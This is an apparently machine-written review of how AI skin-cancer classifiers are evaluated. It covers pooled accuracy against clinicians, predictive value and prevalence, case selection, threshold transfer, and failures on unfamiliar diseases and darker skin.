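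Researchers still often sort lesions into two classes, even when the labels allow more. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses an ISIC collection of 81,155 dermoscopic images and merges six diagnoses into "malignant" and "benign." *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) reduces the classes in HAM10000 and ISIC's 2019 set to melanoma and everything else, although Tschandl and colleagues had published HAM10000 with seven classes partly to move research beyond telling melanomas from moles. Some researchers merge classes because their question is about melanoma, and a binary model is also easier to build and score.

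More data has not changed the mix much. Gröger and colleagues measured how different each year's new public images were from those already available. Researchers released more than a million images between 2017 and 2025, but most of the newer ones were barely more novel than a random sample of the older ones. The main exception was 2024, when ISIC released 401,059 images taken from total-body photographs instead of dermoscopy, each cropped around a single lesion.

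## What does a high score on this task say about a clinic?

A high score on the malignant-versus-benign task shows that a model can sort suspicious lesions about as well as a dermatologist looking at the same pictures. It doesn't show what share of the lesions the model calls malignant would actually be malignant in a particular clinic, because that depends on how common cancer is there and what conditions the other patients have.

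### AI against clinicians, pooled

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) covers 53 studies, published up to August 2022, that compared AI with clinicians on images of skin lesions. The meta-analysis pooled the results of 19 of them, all of which used dermoscopic images and allowed two answers, such as melanoma or mole.

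| Clinicians | Studies | AI: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 87.0% / 77.1% | 79.8% / 73.6% |
| Expert dermatologists | 16 | 86.3% / 78.4% | 84.2% / 74.4% |
| Non-expert dermatologists | 14 | 85.4% / 78.5% | 76.4% / 67.1% |
| Generalists | 5 | 92.5% / 66.5% | 64.6% / 72.8% |

The AI figures change from row to row because each row covers a different set of studies. AI scored about 2 points higher on sensitivity and 4 points higher on specificity than expert dermatologists. Salinas and colleagues call the two clinically comparable, although the difference was statistically significant. The gap between AI and generalists is much larger, but it is based on five studies, in which the AI also raised more false alarms.

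*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) presents the generalist row as the benefit of giving doctors an AI assistant, a gain of 28 points in sensitivity. That is a misreading, because the 92.5% is the sensitivity of AI working alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that did measure assistance, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, in which clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Only four of the studies identified in the meta-analysis took place in clinical settings.

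Of the 53 studies, 39 gave AI a fairly easy test, using images from the same source as the training images. Only 14 used an external test. At least 34 of the 53 drew on public collections such as ISIC and HAM10000, so some test images may also have been in the training data.

In the comparisons with dermatologists, AI had higher sensitivity but lower specificity on external test sets than on internal ones. That could happen if the new images raised more scores above a fixed threshold, but the studies also differ in many other ways, and Salinas and colleagues added this analysis after registering their plan.

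Fifty of the 53 studies were retrospective, meaning the researchers worked from images already on file. The other three were prospective and collected new cases as patients came in, but only one of them qualified for the pooled estimates. AI's sensitivity tended to be higher in the retrospective studies, though one prospective study isn't enough to establish a difference.

Stored images also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. A doctor looking at a photograph can't feel the lesion or ask the patient whether it has changed, and only 18 of the 53 studies supplied clinical information such as the patient's age. One study outside the pool, by Han and colleagues (2020), compared an algorithm with the first clinical impressions of attending physicians. The physicians caught more of the cancers (70.2% against 62.7%) and had higher specificity (95.6% against 90.0%).

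*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 prospective studies of melanoma detection with dermoscopy. AI averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists. The average sensitivity for AI comes from only five studies, with results from 16.4% to 100%, and has a 95% confidence interval of 63.6% to 94.5%, so AI could be noticeably better or worse than dermatologists. In the three studies that tested both on the same patients, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity.

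Two of the 11 studies measured dermatologists working with AI. One was PROVE-AI, the New York study of ADAE, but Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues left its AI-assisted results out of their averages because they had only an AUC. They report a sensitivity of 91.9% for the other study, but their table of counts shows that the dermatologists and AI together caught all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%. The 91.9% appears to be the balanced accuracy, misreported as sensitivity.

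Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, also judged AI and dermoscopy broadly comparable and saw no clear clinical advantage for AI. All ten studies they analyzed are among the 11, so theirs is a second analysis of much the same evidence.

The newest umbrella review (a review of reviews) is *Evaluating the Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Accurately Detecting Skin Cancer* by Jeon, Chun and colleagues (2026). Across 28 reviews, reported sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 48% to 100% and specificity from 36% to 100%. These ranges are too wide for any single figure to represent the accuracy of skin cancer AI. Jeon and colleagues conclude that deep learning models often did at least as well as clinicians, but that prospective testing in real clinical work remains limited.

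### A thousand invented patients

When a tool flags a lesion, the doctor needs to know the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to a clinic with skin problems, and 180 of them have a growth, 20 cancerous and 160 benign. A clinician picks out the growths and checks them with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, slightly better than the pooled figures for AI.

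The tool flags 18 of the 20 cancers and 32 of the 160 benign growths. Of its 50 alarms, 18 are right, so the positive predictive value is 36%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of tested cases that have the disease, here 20 in 180, or 11.1%. The formula then gives (0.9 × 0.111) ÷ (0.9 × 0.111 + 0.2 × 0.889), which is again 36%.

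Suppose researchers had tested the same tool on 100 cancers and 100 benign growths. It would flag 90 of the cancers and 20 of the benign growths, so 82% of the growths it flagged would be cancers. The tool is no better than before, but cancers make up a much larger share of the test set.

A value of 36% is still high enough to justify a biopsy for a doctor who biopsies anything with at least a 5% chance of being cancer. The tool also clears 130 growths, of which 128 (98.5%) are benign. That percentage is high largely because most of the growths are benign to begin with, and calling all 180 benign without looking at them would be right 89% of the time.

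Published predictive values are often closer to the 82% than the 36%. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms for early detection of skin cancer* (Jones, Matin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 272 studies, and the 49 that gave a positive predictive value for melanoma averaged 81%. Many studies give no predictive value. Sollis and colleagues found one in only 13 of the 37 reviews they examined, while 34 reported sensitivity.

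The same effect shows up in real tests. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* lists the counts for several marketed products, including Moleanalyzer Pro and DERM. The three tests below had nearly the same specificity, so most of the difference in the last column comes from how common melanoma was:

| Product and place | Melanomas among the lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were melanoma |
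|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moleanalyzer Pro, Germany | 36 of 72 (50%) | 97% | 78% | 35 of 43 (81%) |
| Moleanalyzer Pro, Canada | 59 of 209 (28%) | 88% | 79% | 52 of 84 (62%) |
| DERM, updated version, one UK clinic | 58 of 2,585 (2%) | 100% | 81% | 58 of 540 (11%) |

The last row is a little unfair to DERM, which also looks for other skin cancers. Some of the 482 alarms that were not melanoma were probably for those.

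### The other 820 patients

In the invented clinic, a clinician did not use the tool on the 820 patients without a growth. If the tool were instead used on every patient and flagged a quarter of those 820, it would produce 205 more false alarms. The 18 detected cancers would then be among 255 alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to 7%.

The quarter is a guess, and the tool's 80% specificity doesn't give a better estimate, because it is the share of benign growths that the tool clears. A tool never tested on rashes might flag almost none of them or almost all. Even if the 80% carried over to rashes, the tool would flag 164 of the 820, and its positive predictive value would be 8%.

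A test's specificity depends on what the people without the disease have instead. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, an article about diagnosing a stomach infection, makes this point about medical tests in general. In studies of skin AI, the alternative has mostly been another growth. Salinas and colleagues found that 43 of the 53 studies they reviewed considered only tumors, and the other 10 also included inflammatory or other conditions.

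A dermatologist with a dermatoscope may never use the tool on a rash, and in that setting the 36% is the fairer figure. Patients and non-specialists can't always tell a growth from a rash. Bowen's disease, an early carcinoma, can look like a patch of eczema, so deciding which patients have a growth takes some of the skill the tool is supposed to supply.

Even a correct answer from the tool is little help to a patient with a rash. "Benign" is correct for someone with ringworm and would improve the tool's test score, but it doesn't distinguish ringworm from eczema. Ringworm needs an antifungal, while eczema often needs a steroid cream, which can make ringworm worse. A tool that answered "benign" for all 980 patients without cancer in the hypothetical clinic would have perfect specificity but would not have helped anyone choose a treatment.

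A family doctor's first decision about a lesion is often whether it needs a biopsy or a specialist's opinion. Of the 272 skin cancer studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, only 6 (2%) tested AI on that kind of decision. Another 100 tested whether it could tell melanoma from benign lesions, usually moles, and 66 tested whether it could tell malignant lesions from benign ones. At least 61% of the studies therefore tested AI on a two-way diagnosis.

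### How the choice of cases changes the score

AUC depends on how difficult the lesions are to classify, but not on prevalence itself. Doubling the number of benign lesions doesn't change it if the new ones are like the old ones. In a hypothetical test set, half the benign lesions are obvious and half closely resemble melanoma. If a model scores a random melanoma above an obvious benign lesion 98% of the time and above a lookalike 70% of the time, its AUC is 0.84. The same model's AUC would be 0.98 without the lookalikes and 0.70 without the obvious benign lesions.

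Tests of DERM show a milder version of this. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* cites a study by Phillips and colleagues in which the AUC was 0.901 on biopsied lesions and 0.958 with control lesions included. In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, DERM's AUC for recognizing benign lesions was about 0.75 to 0.77 on biopsied lesions and about 0.80 to 0.81 on all lesions. Doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them, so those lesions are harder to tell apart.

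The way a study selects lesions can make a model look worse as well as better. All the benign lesions in PROVE-AI had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, which probably helps explain ADAE's specificity of 37.4%. It might correctly classify a larger share of ordinary moles as benign. Selection may also have raised ADAE's sensitivity of 96.8%, because the study included only melanomas that a dermatologist already suspected. It can't show whether ADAE would detect the ones that dermatologists overlook.

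Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed 11 prospective studies, nine of which were similarly restricted to suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions. They think this restriction probably made sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why sensitivity changes too. Most diseases range from barely present to unmistakable, and tests make most of their mistakes near the line between disease and no disease. The paper's example is a pregnancy test, which would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in a community that includes women in the first days of pregnancy. A test moved from a hospital clinic to general practice will typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity.

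Putting a clinic's own prevalence into the formula corrects only part of the error. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for his patients with respiratory symptoms, 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. One study compared hospital patients known to be infected with people from an orthopedic clinic and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At those rates, 78% of the doctor's positive results would be correct. A second study tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which would make only 50% of his positive results correct.

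Very few skin cancer AI systems have been tested in the second kind of study. Of the 272 studies in Jones and colleagues' review, 239 used images from referred or high-risk patients, and 44 used datasets with at least as many malignant lesions as benign ones. Only two included people whom no doctor had referred, and one of those predicted cancer risk from survey answers without images.

The mix of cases can affect whether AI or doctors diagnose more accurately. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tschandl and colleagues varied the share of malignant lesions in the test sets. Expert clinicians got more diagnoses right than AI when the sets contained more malignant lesions, and AI did better when the lesions were chosen at random or were mostly benign.

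### Why a threshold may not transfer

A model can keep its AUC in a new clinic and still produce worse recommendations, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a different camera raised every score by 0.1, the AUC would stay the same, but more lesions would cross the threshold. Sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall, and nobody would notice without checking the results against known diagnoses.

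The camera affects the output. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* compared DERM's answers on images from three phones. Its answers matched 72.9% of the time between the two iPhones, but only 60 to 62% of the time between either iPhone and the Samsung.

The threshold may also need to change even when the images look the same as before. Suppose a test set has 100 cancers and 100 benign growths, and 10 of each get a score near 0.5, so half the lesions with that score are cancers. The invented clinic has eight benign growths for every cancer, so 10 cancers with that score would be accompanied by 80 benign growths, and only 11% of those lesions would be cancers. A doctor who read the score as an even chance of cancer would greatly overestimate the risk, even though the model scores each image as it did before.

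ADAE's threshold held in PROVE-AI, although other models' thresholds have failed on new data. A clinic can check a threshold on its own patients before relying on it, but it needs enough confirmed cancers to do so.

### How many patients a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the disease, however many others are in the study. For a 95% confidence interval, a common approximation is:

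number of cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

If the true sensitivity is about 80%, researchers need 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1², or about 62 cases, to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way. To estimate it to within 5 points, they need about 246. Each case must be a separate patient, because several photographs of one lesion are not independent.

Many published tests are smaller than that. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues accepted studies with as few as 20 melanomas, and with 20 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. At a second UK clinic, DERM caught all 18 melanomas, but *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* gives a 95% interval that reaches down to 82.4%. *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma* describes a primary care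 study in which AI flagged 8 of 15 positive lesions. That is a poor sensitivity, 53%, but with so few cases the interval runs from roughly 30% to 75%.

Researchers can find 62 cases much more easily in an archive than in a clinic. If a condition affects 0.5% of a clinic's patients, they would need about 12,400 consecutive patients to expect 62 cases. They would also need a reliable diagnosis for all 12,400 to count the cases the tool missed. To make a separate estimate for one group of patients, such as people with darker skin, they would need another 62 cases from that group.

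Researchers can save time by collecting known cases from one place and healthy or benign comparisons from another. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) point out in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that such a study can't estimate predictive values directly, because the researchers chose the prevalence. This design also brings back the problem of selected cases, though it may still be the only practical way to begin studying rare diseases.

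Researchers don't need this shortcut for common diseases. Eczema made up 15.1% of the skin visits in the Finnish records that Salava and colleagues analyzed, so researchers could expect 62 cases in about 410 consecutive skin visits. A shortage of patients can't explain why so few researchers have tested AI on eczema.

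## What happens when the classifier meets a disease or skin tone it was not trained on?

When a skin cancer classifier is shown a disease that was not in its training data, it labels it as one that was, often a cancer. In a 2019 contest, the 25 best programs labeled 47% of the images of such diseases as malignant. In a 2022 test, two well-known classifiers missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, although the cancers on dark skin were also mostly rarer types. The networks in both tests are now old, but newer ones often share the design that causes unfamiliar diseases to be mislabeled.

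### Why "none of these" is not an option

Most skin classifiers are closed-set, meaning that they must choose among the classes they trained on, whatever the picture shows. This usually comes from the last step in the network, a formula called softmax. The network first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. Softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

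Because of the division, the probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a network knows only three classes and someone gives it a picture of psoriasis, which is often pink and scaly. The raw scores below are invented:

| Class | Raw score | e^(raw score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | −1 | 0.37 | 4.2% |
| Melanoma | 0 | 1.00 | 11.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2 | 7.39 | 84.4% |

The 84% in the last row means that basal cell carcinoma is the best match of the three, but a doctor could easily read it as an 84% chance of cancer. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so it discards the evidence that none of the three matches well. If all three scores were 10 points lower, the probabilities would be the same.

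A binary classifier has the same problem in a simpler form. A low score for psoriasis would be correct, since psoriasis isn't cancer, but a network trained only on moles and melanomas has had no examples that would teach it to give that score.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data. It might show a disease missing from that data, or a familiar disease on an unfamiliar skin tone or in a photograph from a different camera.

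### Rashes and scars in a cancer contest

ISIC included unfamiliar diseases in its 2019 contest, as *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes. Teams received 25,331 dermoscopic training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included diagnoses missing from the training set, which teams knew they should put in a ninth category, "not trained." According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 test images, about a quarter, belonged in that category.

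For the main task, 64 teams submitted 129 sets of predictions. The best program had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on test images from the HAM10000 source and 58.8% on the new images from Barcelona, which the organizers chose because they were closer to everyday practice.

Unfamiliar diseases explain only part of that fall. The median program scored 68% on the HAM10000 images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the unfamiliar diagnoses, and 42% with them. A ninth class that a program always got wrong would by itself lower 49% to 44%, which accounts for most of the second drop. The larger first drop came from pictures of diseases the programs had trained on. Some of those pictures showed unusual forms of a disease. Across the test set, the top 25 programs correctly labeled 71% of melanomas with visible pigment but only 46% of those without it.

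The top 25 programs chose "not trained" for 11% of the images of unfamiliar diagnoses, no better than picking one of nine answers at random. The contest's best program did so for only 1.6%, even though its team had collected extra training pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts. The scoring may partly explain these results. Balanced accuracy counts every class equally, so the unfamiliar images made up a quarter of the test but only a ninth of the score, and a program that chose "not trained" too often would have lost marks on the other eight classes.

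Combalia and colleagues also report which labels the unfamiliar images received. These are averages for the top 25 programs, with the three cancers added up in the fifth column:

| What the image showed | Basal cell carcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Any cancer | "Not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory disease, such as eczema or psoriasis | 36% | 10% | 3% | 48% | 10% |
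| Infection | 12% | 11% | 7% | 30% | 14% |
| Scar | 44% | 5% | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variation, such as darker patches | 13% | 9% | 31% | 53% | 12% |
| Other benign growth | 28% | 5% | 6% | 39% | 11% |

Color probably explains much of this. Basal cell carcinomas are often pink, and so are scars and most inflamed skin. Normal skin variation includes patches of extra pigment, which the programs often classified as melanoma.

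The 48% false-alarm rate for inflammatory disease is almost twice the 25% assumed for the 820 patients without a growth in the hypothetical clinic. At 48%, the tool would produce 394 false alarms among them, and only 4% of all its alarms would be for cancers. That is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary clinic, because the contest images came from skin cancer clinics, where eczema is more likely to be photographed with a dermoscope if it looks like a tumor.

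Eighteen dermatologists classified some of the same images, choosing from the same nine categories. They recognized 26% of the diagnoses the programs had not been trained on, against an average of 6% for all the programs and 1% for the top three. The top three did better than the dermatologists on basal cell carcinomas (91% against 70%) and moles (76% against 56%). A program's results on diseases it was trained on are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on others. The dermatologists' 26% is also low, but they couldn't examine the rest of the skin, as doctors often do to recognize psoriasis.

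### The same mole, photographed twice

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained several networks to tell melanoma from moles. The networks matched dermatologists on standard benchmarks. The team then ran them on seven test sets, five of which represented settings that the training images didn't cover.

To test performance on unfamiliar diseases, the researchers used actinic keratoses, which are precancerous, and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless. Their main network was less confident about both than about moles, which is what a doctor would want. But when it mistook a keratosis for melanoma, it was about as confident as it was about real melanomas, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to tell the two apart.

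The network's confidence figures were also too high for diseases it had been trained on. On images from a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service, where dermatologists judge photographs remotely, the confidence figures implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but the actual accuracy was 77.2%. The researchers had already adjusted the network's confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of images, but the adjustment did not work for the Veterans Affairs images.

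A network can fail even on a disease and skin tone it was trained on, because its answer can change with how the photograph was taken. The teledermatology set had more than one photograph of 79 lesions, and for 24 of them (30%) the network classified at least one photograph as melanoma and at least one as a mole. Rotating or flipping an image, or changing its brightness or contrast, also changed some answers. Across the test sets, such edits produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, although the researchers had included similar edits in training.

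### Cancers on light and dark skin

The best-known test on dark skin uses Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled it from lesions biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so every image has a pathologist's diagnosis (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, 2022). They recorded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). 208 images show types I and II, 241 show III and IV, and 207 show V and VI.

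They tested three malignant-versus-benign classifiers. ModelDerm was available online. The team built DeepDerm themselves, with a method and data similar to those of Esteva and colleagues' 2017 network, and trained the third on HAM10000. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph, and their majority vote is in the last row. In the table, "light" means types I and II and "dark" means types V and VI:

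| | AUC on original test | AUC on DDI | AUC on DDI, common diseases only | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2% | 6% |
| Dermatologists | | 0.72 | 0.82 | 84% | 40% |

The paper's text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin, but its supplementary table gives 84% and 40%. The table is probably right, because the very small p-value printed beside the comparison fits the table's figures but not the text's.

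An AUC of 0.56 is close to guessing, but the drop from the original tests has several causes. As in PROVE-AI, the benign lesions were hard cases that had worried a doctor enough to biopsy them, and even the dermatologists' AUC was only 0.72. The HAM10000 network had trained entirely on dermoscopic images, while DDI consists of ordinary photographs taken from about six inches away. At its threshold for calling a lesion malignant, the network labeled almost everything benign and found roughly 10 of the 171 cancers, despite having the highest AUC of the three networks.

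A difference between hospitals is a less likely explanation, at least for DeepDerm. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, points out that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites as DDI.

Rare diseases account for some of the drop. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed diagnoses that affect fewer than about 1 in 10,000 people, which left 564 images, every network's AUC rose but stayed below its original score.

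### Skin tone or rare cancers?

The researchers matched the light-skin and dark-skin groups by age, sex, date of the photograph and, where possible, diagnosis. Otherwise, they used a similar diagnosis and kept the proportion of cancers the same. The light-skin group had 49 cancers, 7 of them uncommon types, and the dark-skin group had 48, 32 of them uncommon. Comparing the two groups directly therefore mixes the effect of skin tone with the effect of rarity.

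The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly how many cancers of each kind were caught:

| | Common cancers, light skin | Common cancers, dark skin | Uncommon cancers, light skin | Uncommon cancers, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 32 |

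The dermatologists caught only 29% of uncommon cancers on light skin and 28% on dark skin. On common cancers, they did clearly worse on dark skin than on light skin.

If the cancers on dark skin had included the same proportion of uncommon types as those on light skin, ModelDerm would have caught about 22% of them instead of 12%, and DeepDerm about 29% instead of 23%. On light skin, ModelDerm caught 41% and DeepDerm 69%, so rarity explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The estimate depends heavily on just 16 common cancers on dark skin, so the true size of the gap is very uncertain.

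Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the threshold for flagging a lesion as malignant. ModelDerm and DeepDerm flagged fewer lesions on dark skin, both benign and malignant, so their specificity was higher there (89% against 75% on light skin for ModelDerm, and 68% against 38% for DeepDerm). Among common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was nearly the same on dark skin (0.70) as on light (0.68). It ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but its scores were lower on dark skin, so fewer cancers reached the threshold. A lower threshold for darker skin might recover some of the missed cancers. It wouldn't help DeepDerm much, because its AUC on dark skin was 0.50, the same as guessing.

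### Retraining on more varied images

The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network by training them further on DDI images. They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on light skin and from 0.50 to 0.74 on dark skin. The HAM10000 network's rose from 0.72 to 0.74 on light skin and from 0.57 to 0.77 on dark skin. Fine-tuning closed the gap between light and dark skin, and both networks did better than the dermatologists on dark skin.

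That is encouraging, but each test contained only about 10 cancers on dark skin. None of the tests was external, because the test images came from the same clinics as the new training images.

The team retrained DeepDerm on its original images with three methods designed to make a network perform more evenly across groups, but its AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. The original images had no skin-tone labels, so the methods had to balance across image sources instead. The most likely explanation for the failure is that the training set had too few pictures of dark skin to learn from.

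DDI can't show how well a network recognizes rashes. It contains some eczema, folliculitis and athlete's foot, but only biopsied cases, and each counts simply as benign.

Pham and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found that dermoscopy studies in people with darker skin are generally small and rarely report sensitivity or specificity by skin type. They also note that 96% of the participants in PROVE-AI were White. ADAE's high sensitivity in that study is therefore very little evidence of how well it performs on dark skin. Many datasets don't record skin tone, and *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* gives this as a reason it is hard to judge whether published results apply to other populations.

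### Refusing to answer when confidence is low

The simplest remedy for unfamiliar diseases is to discard low-confidence predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) accepts a diagnosis only if its probability is at least 0.7 and the entropy of all the probabilities is below 1.0. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, from zero when one class has all the probability to a maximum when every class has an equal share. Cases that fail either test can go to a dermatologist.

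The psoriasis picture from the three-class example would pass both tests, with a top probability of 0.844 and an entropy of about 0.52. A confidence threshold catches a picture that falls between two known classes, but it misses an unfamiliar disease that looks like one of them.

Thresholds also reject some correct answers. In one example from the 2026 paper, the network classified a lesion correctly but with a probability of only 0.553, so the rule would have sent it to a dermatologist unnecessarily. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) reports the same trade-off with a different measure of uncertainty. Its method kept some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, although uncertainty was still a useful signal overall. The test used DermaMNIST, a set of very small images made from HAM10000, so it included ambiguous images of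 known lesion types but no unfamiliar diseases.

Some images are hard to diagnose even for experts, which is a separate problem from unfamiliar diseases or skin tones. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of network on ISIC's 2019 images and found that all five got the same images wrong more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then looked at 190 of those images and at 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with the correct diagnosis, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong. Some of the pictures were blurred. Referring such a case to a dermatologist who sees only the same picture would achieve little, and the patient would need a better photograph, an examination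 or a biopsy.

Researchers can also train a network to abstain. Young and colleagues tested gambler's loss, which treats each diagnosis as a bet and lets the network hold back part of its stake when its confidence is low. The method gave no advantage over ordinary training, and the networks were no more likely to abstain on the unfamiliar keratoses than on melanomas.

### Training on rare diseases as "unknown"

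A network may do better if it is trained on examples of what it should reject. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using ordinary photographs of 225 skin conditions, including rashes. They treated the 26 most common conditions as known and the other 199 as outliers. They used 68 of the outliers for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, so every outlier in the test was a disease new to the network. The test had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 of rare ones.

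They compared several ways of spotting the rare cases:

| Method | AUC for telling rare from common | Common cases turned away in order to catch 95% of rare ones | Accuracy on common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability, no outliers in training | 0.721 | 81% | 69.1% |
| One "unknown" class | 0.756 | 72% | 72.8% |
| A separate class for each of 68 rare diseases | 0.794 | 66% | 74.0% |
| Five networks of the previous type combined | 0.830 | 61% | 76.3% |

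A single "unknown" class has to cover dozens of diseases that look nothing like each other. The researchers instead give each rare training disease its own class and add up the probabilities of these classes to get an outlier score. If an unfamiliar disease gets a probability of 0.01 in each of the 68 rare-disease classes, its outlier score is 0.68, even though no single class matches it well. The loss function penalizes the network for choosing the wrong disease and, with a tenth of the weight, for confusing rare diseases with common ones. When the researchers weighted the two penalties equally, accuracy on the common conditions fell to 50.5%.

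The AUC rose steadily as the training data covered more rare diseases, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.794 with all 68. It had not leveled off, so a larger collection might raise it further.

Even the best version would be awkward to use, because most patients would get no diagnosis. In the original collection, the 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases. Out of 1,000 such patients, a detector set to catch 95% of the rare diseases would flag 190 of the 200 patients who had one, but it would also flag about 491 of the 800 with common conditions. Only the remaining 319 people would get a diagnosis, and 10 of them would have a disease the model was not trained on. A clinic could choose a less cautious setting and accept more wrong diagnoses.

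Guha Roy and colleagues tried to weigh those harms by counting a wrong diagnosis as 1 and an unnecessary refusal as 0.5. The setting that scored best on that scale caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare diseases made up 44% of their test, more than twice their share of the original collection, and with fewer of them the best setting would probably refuse less often. The right values also depend on the clinic, because a refusal does much more harm where the nearest dermatologist is a day's travel away than where one is down the hall.

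The combined networks did best on rare diseases that could cause death or permanent harm if untreated, with an AUC of 0.892 on 64 such cases. Their AUC on Fitzpatrick types V and VI was higher, at 0.943. But that figure comes from 28 common and 18 rare cases, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from it.

### Newer outlier detectors

Later methods have not clearly solved the problem. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines images with written descriptions. Its AUC for detecting unfamiliar classes was about 0.86 on ISIC lesion images but only 0.73 on Skin40, a collection of photographs of 40 skin diseases. The tests differ too much to compare these scores directly with the 0.83 from 2021, but broad collections of skin disease still appear to be harder. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient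 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for unusual activity in the parts of a network's internal data that vary little on familiar images, and reports better results than rival methods on a dermatology dataset.

A method that detects one kind of unfamiliar input well may not do as well on another. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, partly on a malignant-versus-benign classifier trained on ISIC images without ink marks or color charts. They checked whether each method flagged images that did contain them. Most methods did better when the ink or chart was close in color to a skin lesion. For one widely used method, the AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

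The experiment used ink rather than a disease, so it doesn't show how these methods would handle psoriasis, but it does show that a detector can miss something a person would spot immediately. A clinic that plans to use a detector on rashes would need to test it on rashes, including those on dark skin, where redness is harder to see in a photograph.

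## Do the results hold on photographs from patients and ordinary clinics?

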